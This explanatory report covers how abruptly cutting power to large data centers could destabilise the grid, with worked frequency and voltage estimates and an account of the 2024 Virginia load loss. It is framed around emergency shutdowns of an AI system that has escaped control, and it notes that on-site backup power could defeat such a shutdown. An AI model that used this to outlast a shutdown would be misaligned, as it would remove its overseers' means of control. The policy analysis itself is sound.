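# Grid stability risks of abruptly dropping gigawatt-scale data-center load

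## Why removing demand can disturb a power grid

Engineers call the demand on a power grid at any moment its load and measure it in megawatts (MW). One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A load loss is a sudden, large drop in demand. Grids routinely absorb small drops, as people turn off ovens and factories end their shifts. But when a gigawatt of load disappears within seconds, frequency and voltage rise, and other equipment may disconnect in response. Data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems, now cause losses of that size. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center load dropped off the grid in Northern Virginia.

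That loss was an accident, but someone could cause a similar one on purpose. If a government ordered AI data centers cut off because an AI system running in them had escaped control, could the cut itself cause blackouts?

### Plans for an emergency halt

A bill before Congress would let the government order a halt by a different route. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on July 23, 2026, two days after the AI company OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office also pointed to two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities, which the Department of Commerce had shut down under an export law.

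Under the bill, the largest AI companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, end users' access to it and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order an AI company to do any of these things, and a company that refused could have to pay up to $20 million a day. The text that Rep. Ted Lieu's office published has no provision on electricity supply, electric utilities or data centers, and *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), from the German broadcaster DW, also describes the switch as non-physical. The bill does require the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider whether a shutdown measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. In late November, the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee and Lieu wanted it passed before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.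 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Cutting a data center's power becomes an option if the company cannot or will not obey orders to stop an out-of-control AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists responses in order of escalation, from monitoring to revoking credentials, shutdown by the developer, shutdown by the data center's operator and forced disconnection from the internet. Cutting grid power comes last because it is the least precise and the costliest. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to use it when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that can be located and no developer can stop the software. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly. The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper, reports that Texas at least requires data centers seeking a grid connection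 after December 31, 2025 to build a switch for cutting their supply in an emergency, though the legislators were worried about electricity shortages.

Some people who work on AI safety would go further and use control of the electricity supply as a policy tool, with disclosure duties for very large grid connections, conditions on access to power, and authority to curtail it in a crisis. In making their case in 2026, proponents listed operational instability among the risks of physical interruption. Whether that risk deserves much weight depends on how a grid works.

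### Frequency

Wires don't store electricity, so generators and batteries have to supply it at the same instant that users draw it. Most of the supply still comes from heavy rotating machines. Steam, water or burning gas pushes a turbine, the turbine turns a generator, and the load on the generator resists the turning. The machine holds a constant speed while the push and the resistance match. If part of the load disappears, the steam, water or gas keeps pushing just as hard, so the machine speeds up, much as a cyclist's legs spin faster when the chain slips off on a climb.

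The speed of a grid's generators sets the frequency of the current. North American grids run at 60 hertz (Hz), or 60 cycles per second, and manufacturers design everything that plugs into them for that frequency. The generators on a grid turn in step, so the frequency is the same throughout the grid, apart from brief local variations. An operator who sees a reading above 60 Hz can infer that total supply exceeds total demand without knowing where the surplus arose.

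The energy in the spinning metal, which engineers call inertia, slows the rise in speed. Within seconds, automatic controls at power plants respond by cutting back the steam, water or fuel. This change in output is the grid's frequency response, and people in control rooms play almost no part in it.

The continental United States has three separate grids of this kind, called interconnections. The Eastern Interconnection covers roughly the area from the Great Plains to the Atlantic, the Western covers the area from the Rocky Mountains to the Pacific, and most of Texas has its own. Only a few converter stations link the three, and they carry limited amounts of power. A surplus in Virginia therefore raises the frequency in Florida and Minnesota but not in Dallas. Losing a gigawatt of demand changes the frequency much less in the Eastern Interconnection, the largest of the three, than in Texas,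 the smallest.

### Voltage

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies from place to place on the grid. It depends on reactive power, the part of the power flow in an alternating-current system that moves back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of lines, transformers and motors without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power in an area raises the voltage there, and a shortage lowers it. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so operators have to balance it locally.

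Heavily loaded power lines absorb reactive power, and lightly loaded ones produce it. To hold the voltage up around a cluster of data centers, operators switch in banks of capacitors, which supply reactive power. If the data centers suddenly disconnect, the lines around them lighten and begin to produce reactive power while the capacitors continue to supply it, and the voltage jumps within a fraction of a second. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, explains in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that losing a large load raises frequency because generation exceeds load, and raises voltage because less power flows through the system.

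Location therefore matters far more for voltage than for frequency. If ten 100 MW data centers disconnect at once, the Eastern Interconnection has a gigawatt of excess generation, and its frequency rises by about the same amount whether the data centers are spread across ten eastern states or concentrated in one Virginia county. The voltage problem is much worse when they are all in one county.

### From surplus to blackout

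Losing demand leaves the grid with a surplus of power, but protective equipment can turn that surplus into a shortage and cause a blackout. Power plants, wind and solar farms, large batteries and large customers all have devices that disconnect them when voltage or frequency leaves a safe range, since staying connected could wreck them. A plant that disconnects because frequency is too high helps by reducing the excess supply. But each device acts separately on its own settings, so nothing guarantees that together they will disconnect the right amount of supply.

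Power plants that disconnect because of high voltage may remove more supply than the surplus created by the lost load. Frequency then falls below 60 Hz, and if it falls far enough, automatic switches cut power to whole districts to protect the rest of the system. The disconnected plants also can no longer absorb reactive power, so voltage rises further at nearby plants and can cause them to disconnect too. Engineers call a chain of disconnections like this a cascade.

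The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the Texas grid, outlines the same sequence in *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026). A line fails in a thunderstorm, voltage dips briefly, and a large data center disconnects. The sudden loss of demand then raises frequency and voltage, potentially far enough for more equipment to disconnect. ERCOT presents a wider outage as a possibility, but it has repeatedly seen data centers and cryptocurrency miners disconnect during disturbances that the grid would otherwise have handled without incident. To prevent this, its rules have since August 2026 required ride-through from many large computing sites, meaning that they must stay connected through brief disturbances.

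Ride-through rules address unintended disconnections, such as those triggered by lightning, which come without warning. They don't protect the grid when someone deliberately disconnects the load, though whoever orders the disconnection can warn grid operators first.

### Who keeps the balance

In much of the United States, a grid operator such as ERCOT balances supply and demand for a whole region and tells power plants how much to produce. The largest is PJM Interconnection, which serves more than 67 million people from Chicago to Virginia, according to Bloomberg's *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households* (2026). Utilities own most of the lines and substations and deal with the customers, and the utility is normally the one that can open the circuit breaker feeding a particular data center.

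In August 2026, PJM proposed a procedure for times of scarce supply. It would notify utilities to reduce or transfer data centers' demand before any household lost power. PJM said it had no authority to curtail those sites itself and would need others to cooperate, according to a Reuters report that the technology news site Slashdot reproduced.

NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversee the operators and utilities. NERC works with six regional bodies, and FERC approves NERC's standards and makes them binding. The standards were developed around the companies that own and run the grid. In its January 2025 review, NERC still listed as an open question whether large electricity users should have to register with it.

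In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious, about computing loads. The trade publication Utility Dive reported that the alert was intended for transmission owners and operators, reliability coordinators and balancing authorities, all on the grid's side of the customer's meter. Davis (2026), in a compliance briefing at PJM, said NERC issued the alert because customers had shed large loads within seconds, leaving little or no room for a real-time response.

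### Why planners prepared for the opposite problem

NERC notes in its review that engineers have historically planned the grid for large losses of generation, but not for simultaneous load losses of comparable size. A big power plant connects a gigawatt through one set of switches and will eventually fail without warning, so operators keep enough spare capacity ready to replace the largest single source they might lose. Engineers had little reason to plan for a similar loss of demand, because a city's gigawatt was spread across several hundred thousand homes, shops and workshops whose owners had no common reason to switch off in the same second.

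After a plant fails, the grid needs generators that can raise their output, whereas after a sudden loss of load it needs generators that can lower their output quickly and equipment near the lost load that can absorb reactive power. A grid with ample reserves against a shortage may have little of either capability where it is needed.

A single customer can now draw as much power as a power plant produces. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at the largest AI campus it tracks, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 MW in November 2026. For comparison, the city of San Diego averages about 800 MW. The campus's demand on the grid may be higher than its computing load because cooling also needs power, or lower if the site has its own generators.

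A single disturbance can also disconnect many data centers at once. Power Magazine explains that designers set data-center equipment to leave the grid after even a slight disturbance, because switching to batteries costs them nothing and a crashed rack of servers is expensive. Companies then copied the same designs from campus to campus, so many buildings can respond the same way. Cuthrell (2026), writing for an electrical engineering site, compares the speed of the resulting losses of demand, some above 1,000 MW, to that of a large generator failing. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), planning studies did not predict the series of events that NERC has analyzed in the Eastern and Texas interconnections since 2022.

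### Losing the load without stopping the computers

In a backup transfer, a data center switches to its batteries, which removes its load from the grid while its computers keep working. The batteries take over at once and power the computers for a short time, long enough for backup generators to start if the grid does not recover. The site can then run at full power until its fuel runs out or its generators fail. The grid can therefore lose a gigawatt of load while people using an AI model hosted at the site may not notice any interruption.

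Federal officials already count on data centers being able to leave the grid and run on backup power, so that nobody has to shut them down. In January 2026, during a severe cold snap, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorized PJM to direct data centers and other large facilities to switch on their backup generators, which would free electricity for households and hospitals. Similar orders over the summer covered utilities operating in 30 states, although grid operators told Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organization, that the heat waves had not yet forced them to use the authority. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports another order in October.

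Backup power makes it harder to halt AI in an emergency. If a utility opens the breaker to a campus with working backup power, the grid takes the full shock of losing the load, but the AI system keeps running. Colgan and colleagues count backup power among the main ways a shutdown order could fail, and note that it kept data centers running in two recent events. To stop the computers, someone would have to disable the batteries and generators on site, or block fuel deliveries and wait for the fuel to run out.

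Stopping AI models can also disturb the grid, even if no one cuts the power, which matters for the Kill Switch Act. AI chips draw far less power when idle than when working, so a company that obeyed an order to stop its models everywhere at once would reduce the load on the grid, perhaps by a great deal. Idling servers and cooling would still draw some power. But if the drop were large and fast enough, grid operators would face the same rise in frequency and voltage as if a utility had cut the power.

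## Calculating how far frequency and voltage rise

Suppose a grid instantly loses 3,000 MW of data-center load. That is twice what dropped off in Northern Virginia in July 2024 and less than the 3,800 MW that dropped off in July 2026. A few sites could account for a loss this large. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta plans 5,000 MW of computing at a single campus in Louisiana. Two short formulas give a fair estimate of how the frequency would respond. Voltage is harder to estimate because it depends on the lines, capacitors and power plants near the lost load.

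### The first second

How quickly the surplus power speeds up the grid's generators depends on how much energy they already hold:

initial rate of rise = f0 × ΔP ÷ (2 × E)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, 60 Hz, and ΔP is the lost load in MW. E is the kinetic energy of all the machines that turn in step with the grid, in megawatt-seconds (MW·s). A 1 MW source delivers one MW·s each second. The 2 is there because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a generator turning 1% faster has about 2% more energy.

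The same relation holds for a lost power plant, except that the frequency falls. In *Inertia Estimation and Trend Analysis of the United States Power Grid Interconnections*, Dulal, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this relation to estimate the inertia of the three US grids from how fast the frequency changed in 1,155 disturbances between 2013 and 2023. They could use some losses of load as well as power plant failures, because a pumped-storage plant draws a lot of power while it pumps water uphill, and the frequency jumps when the pumps stop.

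Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, reports in its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) that the grid's lowest inertia of 2025 was 118,300 MW·s, in the late morning of March 18. Demand at the time was 48,973 MW, so the stored energy could have supplied the grid for about two and a half seconds. Losing 3,000 MW of load in that hour would have started the frequency rising at 60 × 3,000 ÷ (2 × 118,300), or 0.76 Hz per second. If nothing had slowed it, the frequency would have reached 61 Hz in 1.3 seconds.

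A simulation of the opposite event, a sudden loss of generation, provides a check on the formula. ERCOT's white paper *Inertia* (2018, since updated) reports a simulated failure of the two largest generating units in Texas, which total 2,805 MW. With 99,000 MW·s of inertia, the estimated fall in frequency was from 59.7 to 59.3 Hz in 0.416 seconds, or 0.96 Hz per second. The formula gives 0.85. Most of the difference probably arises because the grid also loses the inertia of the failed units, which is about 12,000 MW·s for two nuclear units like these. With the remaining 87,000 MW·s, the formula gives 0.97. Disconnecting a data center removes little inertia, so the frequency should change slightly more slowly than it would after losing the same amount of generation.

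The estimate for the Eastern Interconnection is rougher. ESIG, an association of grid engineers and researchers, puts the region's peak load at about 750 GW, ten times that of Texas. If the region's inertia is also ten times as large, losing 3,000 MW of load would make the frequency initially rise at 0.08 Hz per second. ESIG also says a large loss of generation in the East makes the frequency fall at about 0.1 Hz per second. If that loss was 4,500 MW, one of the sizes given in the NERC presentation *Frequency Response Panel* (Velummylum, 2018), losing 3,000 MW of load would make the frequency initially rise at 0.07 Hz per second. By either estimate, the frequency in the East would start to rise about a tenth as fast as in Texas.

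### Where the frequency comes to rest

The initial rate holds only briefly, until the grid's frequency response takes effect. The frequency peaks, drops back a little and settles somewhere above 60 Hz, where it stays until slower controls and operators bring it down. The settled level follows from a simple division:

settled rise = ΔP ÷ frequency response

NERC measures frequency response after large disturbances by comparing the frequency just before the event with its average between 20 and 52 seconds afterwards. According to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025), the average response in 2024 was 1,658 MW per 0.1 Hz in Texas and 2,673 MW per 0.1 Hz in the East. At those rates, losing 3,000 MW of load would raise the settled frequency by 0.18 Hz in Texas and 0.11 Hz in the East. NERC also publishes lower values based on the most extreme frequency in each event, which can be used to estimate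 the peak.

| Loss of 3,000 MW, starting from 60 Hz | Texas | Eastern |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rate of rise | 0.76 Hz per second | about 0.07 Hz per second |
| Peak, with the average response of 2024 | 60.38 Hz | 60.14 Hz |
| Peak, with the weakest response of 2024 | 60.60 Hz | 60.29 Hz |
| Settled level, with the average response | 60.18 Hz | 60.11 Hz |
| Settled level, with the weakest response | 60.35 Hz | 60.24 Hz |

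The settled levels are closer together than the grids' sizes would suggest because the Eastern Interconnection, though ten times as large as the Texas grid, had an average frequency response only 1.6 times as large. Texas's response has since improved. Texas RE's *Resource Adequacy Detailed Analysis* gives an average of 2,127 MW per 0.1 Hz for the six events it evaluated in 2025, which would lower the settled rise to 0.14 Hz and the peak to about 60.29 Hz. One likely reason for the improvement is that Texas had more than 16 GW of batteries by the end of 2025, and batteries can change their output in a fraction of a second.

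The Eastern grid's size mainly gives controls more time to act. In one scenario that Velummylum presented, the Eastern frequency took 11.7 seconds to fall to its lowest point, 59.735 Hz, after a 6,800 MW loss of generation. Controls in Texas have much less time.

The peaks and settled levels are best treated as estimates, for two reasons. First, 3,000 MW lies outside the range of recent experience. The largest disturbances that NERC counted between 2020 and 2024 were roughly 1,400 MW in Texas and 1,900 MW in the East, half the loss it uses for planning on each grid. Second, the values mainly describe how well a grid handles a shortage. NERC's *2023 Frequency Response Annual Analysis* (2023) excludes losses of load from its comparison of each grid's performance. Applying the numbers to a surplus assumes that generators can reduce output as readily as they increase it.

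That assumption looks reasonable for small losses in Texas. Gravois's *Engaging with Large Loads* lists 24 occasions on which cryptocurrency mines suddenly cut their load by 102 to 432 MW, and the frequency typically rose to 60.02–60.04 Hz. The 2024 average for the extreme point predicts peaks of 60.01–60.05 Hz.

### Why the hour matters

Losing 3,000 MW of load disturbs the grid more at some hours than at others. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect through electronics and add no spinning mass, so inertia depends on how many conventional generators are running. Those generators supply the net load, which is the demand left after wind and solar. When net load is low, electricity prices are low or even negative, and many owners leave their plants off.

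From 2013 to 2024, Texas's lowest-inertia hour each year fell between midnight and 4 a.m. in spring or autumn, when people use little heating or air conditioning. The record low, 109,000 MW·s, was in March 2021. In 2025 the lowest hour moved to late morning, presumably because Texas now has so much solar power. At 224,000 MW·s, the highest inertia ERCOT simulated, losing 3,000 MW of load would make the frequency initially rise at 0.40 Hz per second, about half the rate at the March 2021 low.

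ERCOT's control room monitors inertia and starts extra generators if it drops below 105,000 MW·s. ERCOT set the minimum at 100,000 MW·s so that the grid could survive losing its two largest generating units. Some customers help in that emergency by disconnecting, which would not help with the surplus of generation caused by a sudden loss of data-center load.

Data centers run day and night, so their share of demand is greatest when other demand is low. A loss of 3,000 MW would be 3.5% of Texas's record demand. In the March hour, it would have been 6% of total demand and about a quarter of the 12,290 MW that wind and solar did not meet.

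A steam or gas plant can lower its output only to a certain minimum, below which it cannot run steadily and has to shut down. For example, a 500 MW unit with a 200 MW minimum might be producing 450 MW on a hot afternoon and could cut its output by 250 MW within seconds or minutes. On a mild, windy night, its owner may keep it at 210 MW to avoid the cost of stopping and restarting it, which leaves only 10 MW to cut. If half of a grid's usual response were missing for this reason, the settled frequency rise would double. For Texas at the 2024 average, it would go from 0.18 to 0.36 Hz.

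Wind and solar farms usually produce all they can, so they have nothing to add in a shortage, but they can cut output quickly in a surplus if their controls respond to high frequency. Batteries can absorb a surplus by charging, unless they are full or already charging at their maximum rate, as many would be on a sunny spring morning. Low inertia means frequency will start rising quickly, but how far it rises depends on how much wind, solar and battery capacity is ready to respond.

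### Reactive power from the lines

Voltage is harder to estimate than frequency, and studies of load loss sometimes leave it for later. *Frequency Response and Load Loss* (Willis, 2025) presents preliminary simulations for the Western Interconnection that cover frequency but not voltage.

Two effects compete inside every power line. The wires and the ground beneath them act as a long capacitor, which produces reactive power at a nearly constant rate as long as the voltage is steady. Engineers call this the line's charging. The current also creates a magnetic field around the wires, which absorbs reactive power, and this absorption grows with the square of the current. At one particular power flow, the surge impedance loading (SIL), the two effects cancel. Above its SIL a line absorbs reactive power on balance, and below it the line produces some. As long as the voltage stays near normal,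 a good approximation is:

net reactive output = charging × (1 − (P ÷ SIL)²)

A line's net reactive power output, measured in megavars (MVAr), is its charging × (1 − (P/SIL)²), where P is the power flowing through the line and SIL is its surge impedance loading. For illustration, a high-voltage line to a cluster of data centers might have an SIL of 900 MW and charging of 100 MVAr. If it carries 1,800 MW, twice its SIL, which is possible on a short line with thick conductors, its net output is 100 × (1 − 4) = −300 MVAr, so it absorbs 300 MVAr.

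Then 1,350 MW of data-center load disconnects, and the flow drops to 450 MW, half the SIL. The line now produces a net 100 × (1 − 0.25) = 75 MVAr. The loss of load alone has shifted the local reactive power balance by 375 MVAr, almost four times the line's charging.

Because of the square in the formula, each successive cut of equal size has a smaller effect. The first 450 MW to leave this line shifts the reactive power balance by 175 MVAr, the second by 125 MVAr and the third by 75 MVAr. The most heavily loaded lines therefore produce the largest shift per megawatt lost.

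### Capacitors and generators

Suppose the utility had switched in 300 MVAr of capacitor banks to offset the reactive power the loaded line was absorbing. The banks stay connected after the load drops because their controls typically wait seconds or minutes before acting, to avoid responding to every brief voltage change. The area now has 300 MVAr from the capacitors that the line no longer absorbs, plus 75 MVAr from the line itself.

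Engineers estimate the voltage rise at a location by dividing the surplus reactive power by the short-circuit capacity there, which measures, in megavolt-amperes (MVA), how firmly the rest of the grid holds the voltage. With a short-circuit capacity of 10,000 MVA, a surplus of 375 MVAr raises the voltage by about 3.75%, from the normal 1 per unit to 1.0375 per unit. In a weaker part of the grid with 5,000 MVA, the rise would be twice as large.

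Nearby power plants can absorb some of the surplus reactive power. A generator's rotor is an electromagnet, and when the voltage rises, an automatic regulator weakens the rotor's field until the generator absorbs reactive power. But if the field becomes too weak, the generator can slip out of step with the grid, and parts of it can overheat, so a limiter stops the regulator well before that point. The electronics in wind farms, solar farms and batteries can also absorb reactive power, within their own limits.

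The limits make large losses disproportionately bad. If the plants near the data centers can absorb 200 MVAr between them, they take up just over half of the 375 MVAr surplus, and the remaining 175 MVAr raises the voltage by 1.75%. If two such lines lose their load at once, the surplus is 750 MVAr, the plants still absorb only 200, and the other 550 MVAr raises the voltage by 5.5%, about three times as much as when one line loses its load. The capacitors add slightly to the rise because their output grows with the square of the voltage. At 1.055 per unit, they produce 11% more reactive power than at normal voltage.

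When few conventional plants are running, fewer generators can absorb a surplus, so low-inertia hours can also be bad for voltage. In a 2026 report quoted by Utility Dive, NERC links growing operational complexity to regions with reduced inertia and to periods of light load with a lot of renewable power.

### Transmission bottlenecks

Losing load can also overload power lines. Some areas generate more power than they use and send the rest elsewhere. When load inside such an area disappears, the lines leading out have to carry the extra power. Flow decreases on the lines feeding the data centers and on lines that bring power into an area that cannot supply itself.

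A windy district might generate 5,000 MW and use 3,000 MW, including 1,000 MW in data centers. It exports the other 2,000 MW over lines with a combined limit of 2,500 MW. If the data centers disconnect, local use falls to 2,000 MW while the generators, for the moment, still produce 5,000 MW. Exports jump to 3,000 MW, which is 500 MW over the lines' limit. Frequency response corrects little of this overload because it spreads the cut in generation across the whole interconnection, and most of the generators that respond are outside the district.

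How serious it is to exceed a flow limit depends on the kind of limit. Lines can usually run too hot for some minutes before they sag or are damaged, which gives operators time to turn generators down. Other limits guard against flows that could make the voltage collapse or split the grid, and operators may have no time to act if those are exceeded.

Gravois explains that ERCOT has already lowered the limits on some groups of lines because a sudden loss of load could immediately push the flow past a limit. The lower limits force generators behind the bottleneck to produce less. In the example, operators would have to hold exports to 1,500 MW at all times to leave room for the data centers' 1,000 MW, giving up 500 MW of wind power every windy hour to guard against an event that may never happen.

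The effect of losing a data center can change with the weather, even within one area. Texas RE describes stability limits on the power that West Texas sends east, and two newer limits on imports into the far west of the state when there is little wind or sun. Losing a data center there on a still evening would relieve the lines, while losing it on a windy morning could overload them.

### What the formulas leave out

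All these calculations assume that the machines on the grid stay connected. In a real disturbance, protective equipment may disconnect generators or load within a second or two. In the earlier example, where two lines lost their load together and voltage rose to 1.055 per unit, a solar farm set to disconnect at 1.05 would drop out, while one set to 1.10 would keep running. Generators that disconnect shrink the surplus or even reverse it, and data centers that switch to their batteries add to it. In either case, ΔP is no longer 3,000 MW, and the frequency must be recalculated.

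Location also affects frequency, at least in the first moments. The formulas treat frequency as uniform across an interconnection, but Dulal and colleagues show that it changes first and fastest near a disturbance. During one loss of generation in the West, frequency plunged in Wyoming while it declined gradually in other states, and the same happened in Florida during an Eastern event. Frequency at a power plant next to a lost data-center cluster could therefore rise much faster than the grid average, and the plant's protection responds to local conditions.

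For accidental losses, even the amount of load lost is uncertain. In the Texas events that Gravois lists, the affected sites cut very different shares of their consumption, possibly because the voltage dipped by different amounts or because their owners had chosen different protection schemes. ERCOT could not easily determine the cause because the sites were not registered market participants and it had limited means of investigating them. A utility that opened the breakers on purpose could measure the load behind them beforehand, but it would still need to know the settings of nearby power plants and of the data centers it planned to keep running.

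## The July 2024 loss of 1,500 MW in Northern Virginia

Just after 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a transmission line in Northern Virginia. An arrestor diverts lightning surges into the ground, and a failed one can permanently short-circuit the line. Over the next minute and a half, data centers drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected from the grid, and most of that load stayed off for hours.

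NERC's January 2025 incident review is the fullest public account, but it gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection. PJM later placed the event in its Dominion zone, where Dominion Energy is the main utility. Grid Status, a company that publishes electricity-market data, reports in *Byte Blackouts* that a thunderstorm was passing over at the time and, citing Reuters, that the line was near Fairfax. Dominion put the loss at 1,551 MW, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025). That was about a fifteenth of the zone's peak demand that summer, which was 23,127 MW according to Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026).

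### Six short circuits in 82 seconds

The line ran at 230 kilovolts (kV), a voltage that utilities use to move bulk power between substations. When a short circuit, or fault, occurs on such a line, circuit breakers at both ends open within a few hundredths of a second to isolate the line. Most faults on overhead lines are brief, such as when lightning jumps across an insulator or a branch touches a wire and falls away, so automatic controls close the breakers again after a pause and the line usually returns to service. If the fault is still there, the breakers reopen and the controls try again, up to a set number of times.

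The fault on July 10 was permanent, so every attempt to restore the line caused another short circuit. The controls made three attempts at each end, the first at both ends together and the rest at staggered times. There were six faults in all, including the original. The table uses NERC's timings.

| Voltage dip | Cause | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrestor fails | 0 | 42 |
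| 2 | First reclosing, both ends together | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | Second reclosing, end A | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | Second reclosing, end B | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | Third reclosing, end A | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | Third reclosing, end B | 81.7 | 59 |

Apart from the arrestor, the utility's equipment worked as designed. The longest fault lasted only four cycles of the 60 Hz current. When protective equipment isolates a short circuit this quickly, engineers call it a normally cleared fault, and they plan the grid expecting such faults to happen often.

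A fault lowers the voltage over a wide area while it lasts, because current flows toward it from every direction. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) lists this one as a single-phase fault, meaning that only one of the line's three sets of wires was shorted to ground. In the area that lost load, the voltage fell to 25% to 40% of normal (0.25 to 0.40 per unit). The six dips together lasted about a third of a second.

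### Why the data centers left

Customers' own protective equipment, not the utility, disconnected the load, and NERC found that all of the lost load belonged to data centers. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025), which presents NERC's investigation, reports about 60 separate load points at 25 to 30 substations, each losing between 2 and 85 MW. Even the largest of these losses was less than 6% of the total. The total was so large because dozens of sites reacted to the same voltage dips.

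Each voltage dip on July 10 was severe enough to justify the data centers' response. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that computer equipment tends to drop out when the voltage falls to between 0.5 and 0.7 per unit, depending on how long the dip lasts. Planners who don't know a site's settings can assume that it will disconnect from the grid if the voltage stays below 0.7 per unit for 20 milliseconds. Every dip that day was much deeper than that and lasted at least twice as long.

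An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over in a backup transfer, and its type affects how soon the load returns to the grid.

A static UPS uses batteries and power electronics. Some data centers install 2 to 5 MW units that each serve a section of the building, while others put a 3 or 4 kW unit in every server rack. In the most protective arrangement, grid power always passes through the UPS, so a voltage dip never reaches the servers. Some sites save energy by feeding the servers directly from the grid and having the UPS take over within milliseconds when it detects a problem. In either case, the UPS returns the servers to grid power once the voltage recovers.

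With typical settings from a NERC (2026) conference, a static UPS that has switched to its battery waits for one second of stable voltage, then takes ten seconds to shift the load back to the grid. A site with those settings that left the grid at the first dip on July 10 would have been back at full load about 12 seconds later, before the third dip.

A diesel rotary UPS stores energy in a flywheel. When the voltage dips, the flywheel keeps a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine, which takes over before the flywheel runs down. Staff typically have to switch the site back to the grid by hand, so a single fault lasting a few hundredths of a second can remove the load for a long time.

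### Three dips in a minute

Static UPS systems should have brought their load back within seconds, yet most of the missing load stayed off. According to Bauer's slides, this puzzled the investigators until members of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, explained that some sites also count voltage dips. A typical counter allows two dips within a minute. At the third, the site switches to its backup system and stays there until someone reconnects it manually. Owners can add a counter to either kind of static UPS.

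The counter is sensible from an owner's point of view, because several dips in quick succession may be the start of an outage that outlasts the batteries. The coalition also told NERC that cooling is critical after a disturbance, since servers running on batteries keep producing heat. Moving to generators early burns some diesel, but waiting too long could shut down the building.

On July 10, the third voltage dip came less than 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. By then, the voltage had been low for a total of one-sixth of a second. NERC attributes most of the load loss to how the line's reclosing sequence interacted with the counters. NERC doesn't break down the remaining 240 MW or so, but rotary systems, which would have disconnected at the first dip, may account for some of it.

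In a briefing for FERC, NERC (2025) noted that automatic reclosing typically results in three faults within a minute, which is the pattern the counters are set to detect. Any lasting fault near a cluster of data centers with the same settings could therefore have a similar effect.

Small changes by either the utility or the data centers could prevent such a loss. If the controls on this line had waited 61 seconds after the first dip to begin the second round of reclosing, with the later intervals unchanged, no 60-second period would have contained three dips. The margin would have been only about 0.4 seconds, and a site with a longer counting window would still have disconnected from the grid. NERC advised utilities to consider sensitive loads when they configure reclosing, and Dominion told Virginia's regulators that adjusting its reclosing practice was one of its options.

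Sites exposed to the same fault also responded differently. Nakamura (2026), who works for a company that makes power monitors, describes records from 29 of the 70 affected data centers. Ten disconnected after the third dip and stayed off, seven disconnected and came back, and twelve stayed on the grid throughout. These 29 may not be typical, since they were included because they had monitors installed.

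Because of this variation, a utility would have needed to know each site's equipment and settings, as well as the depth and length of the dips, to work out the size of the loss. According to Nakamura, whose employer has an interest in selling more detailed monitoring, recorders at the substations confirmed that load had disappeared but were not enough to explain why. Dominion reached a similar view, though, and told the regulators that detailed measurements at each customer's connection were critical.

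### How the grid responded

Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to 60 Hz in about four minutes. The Eastern Interconnection's average response in 2024 implies a higher peak, about 60.07 Hz for a loss of 1,500 MW, or 60.06 Hz for just the 1,260 MW that disconnected together. Frequency may have been slightly below 60 Hz before the loss, as it often is, so it may have risen by more than 0.047 Hz.

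Even so, the result supports the assumption behind such estimates that generators can cut output as readily as they raise it. But the event happened on a summer evening with high demand, when many power plants were probably running well above their minimum output, so it is much weaker evidence about a mild spring night.

The sudden surplus also lowered electricity prices. Grid Status found that the basic energy price across PJM fell from about $134 to $56.70 per megawatt-hour in five minutes, which gave the most expensive plants a reason to reduce output. At Beaumeade, a substation next to a data center, the surcharge for congested power lines fell by about 97% from about $159 per megawatt-hour. The lines into the area had been carrying as much as they safely could, and the loss of load relieved them. The thunderstorm was also reducing demand for air conditioning, but that decline took hours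 and can't explain most of a five-minute drop.

PJM had few fast resources for absorbing the surplus. It pays some power plants and batteries to follow automatic signals that correct small imbalances. Grid Status reports that the slower of PJM's two services of this kind increased by 110 MW during that hour. The total capacity PJM bought from the faster service, which suits batteries, fell. PJM had only about 400 MW of batteries installed at the time of the analysis, compared with nearly 8,000 MW in Texas. Most of the initial correction must therefore have come from ordinary generators throughout the Eastern Interconnection, each reducing its output a little.

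Frequency would have recovered with little help from Virginia, but voltage depended on fewer machines, and local operators had to correct it. Voltage peaked at 1.07 per unit, about 246 kV on the 230 kV network. Nakamura reports that the overvoltage lasted seven minutes and that the utility removed nine capacitor banks and 1,400 MVAr of reactive power to bring it down.

### How close the grid came to trouble

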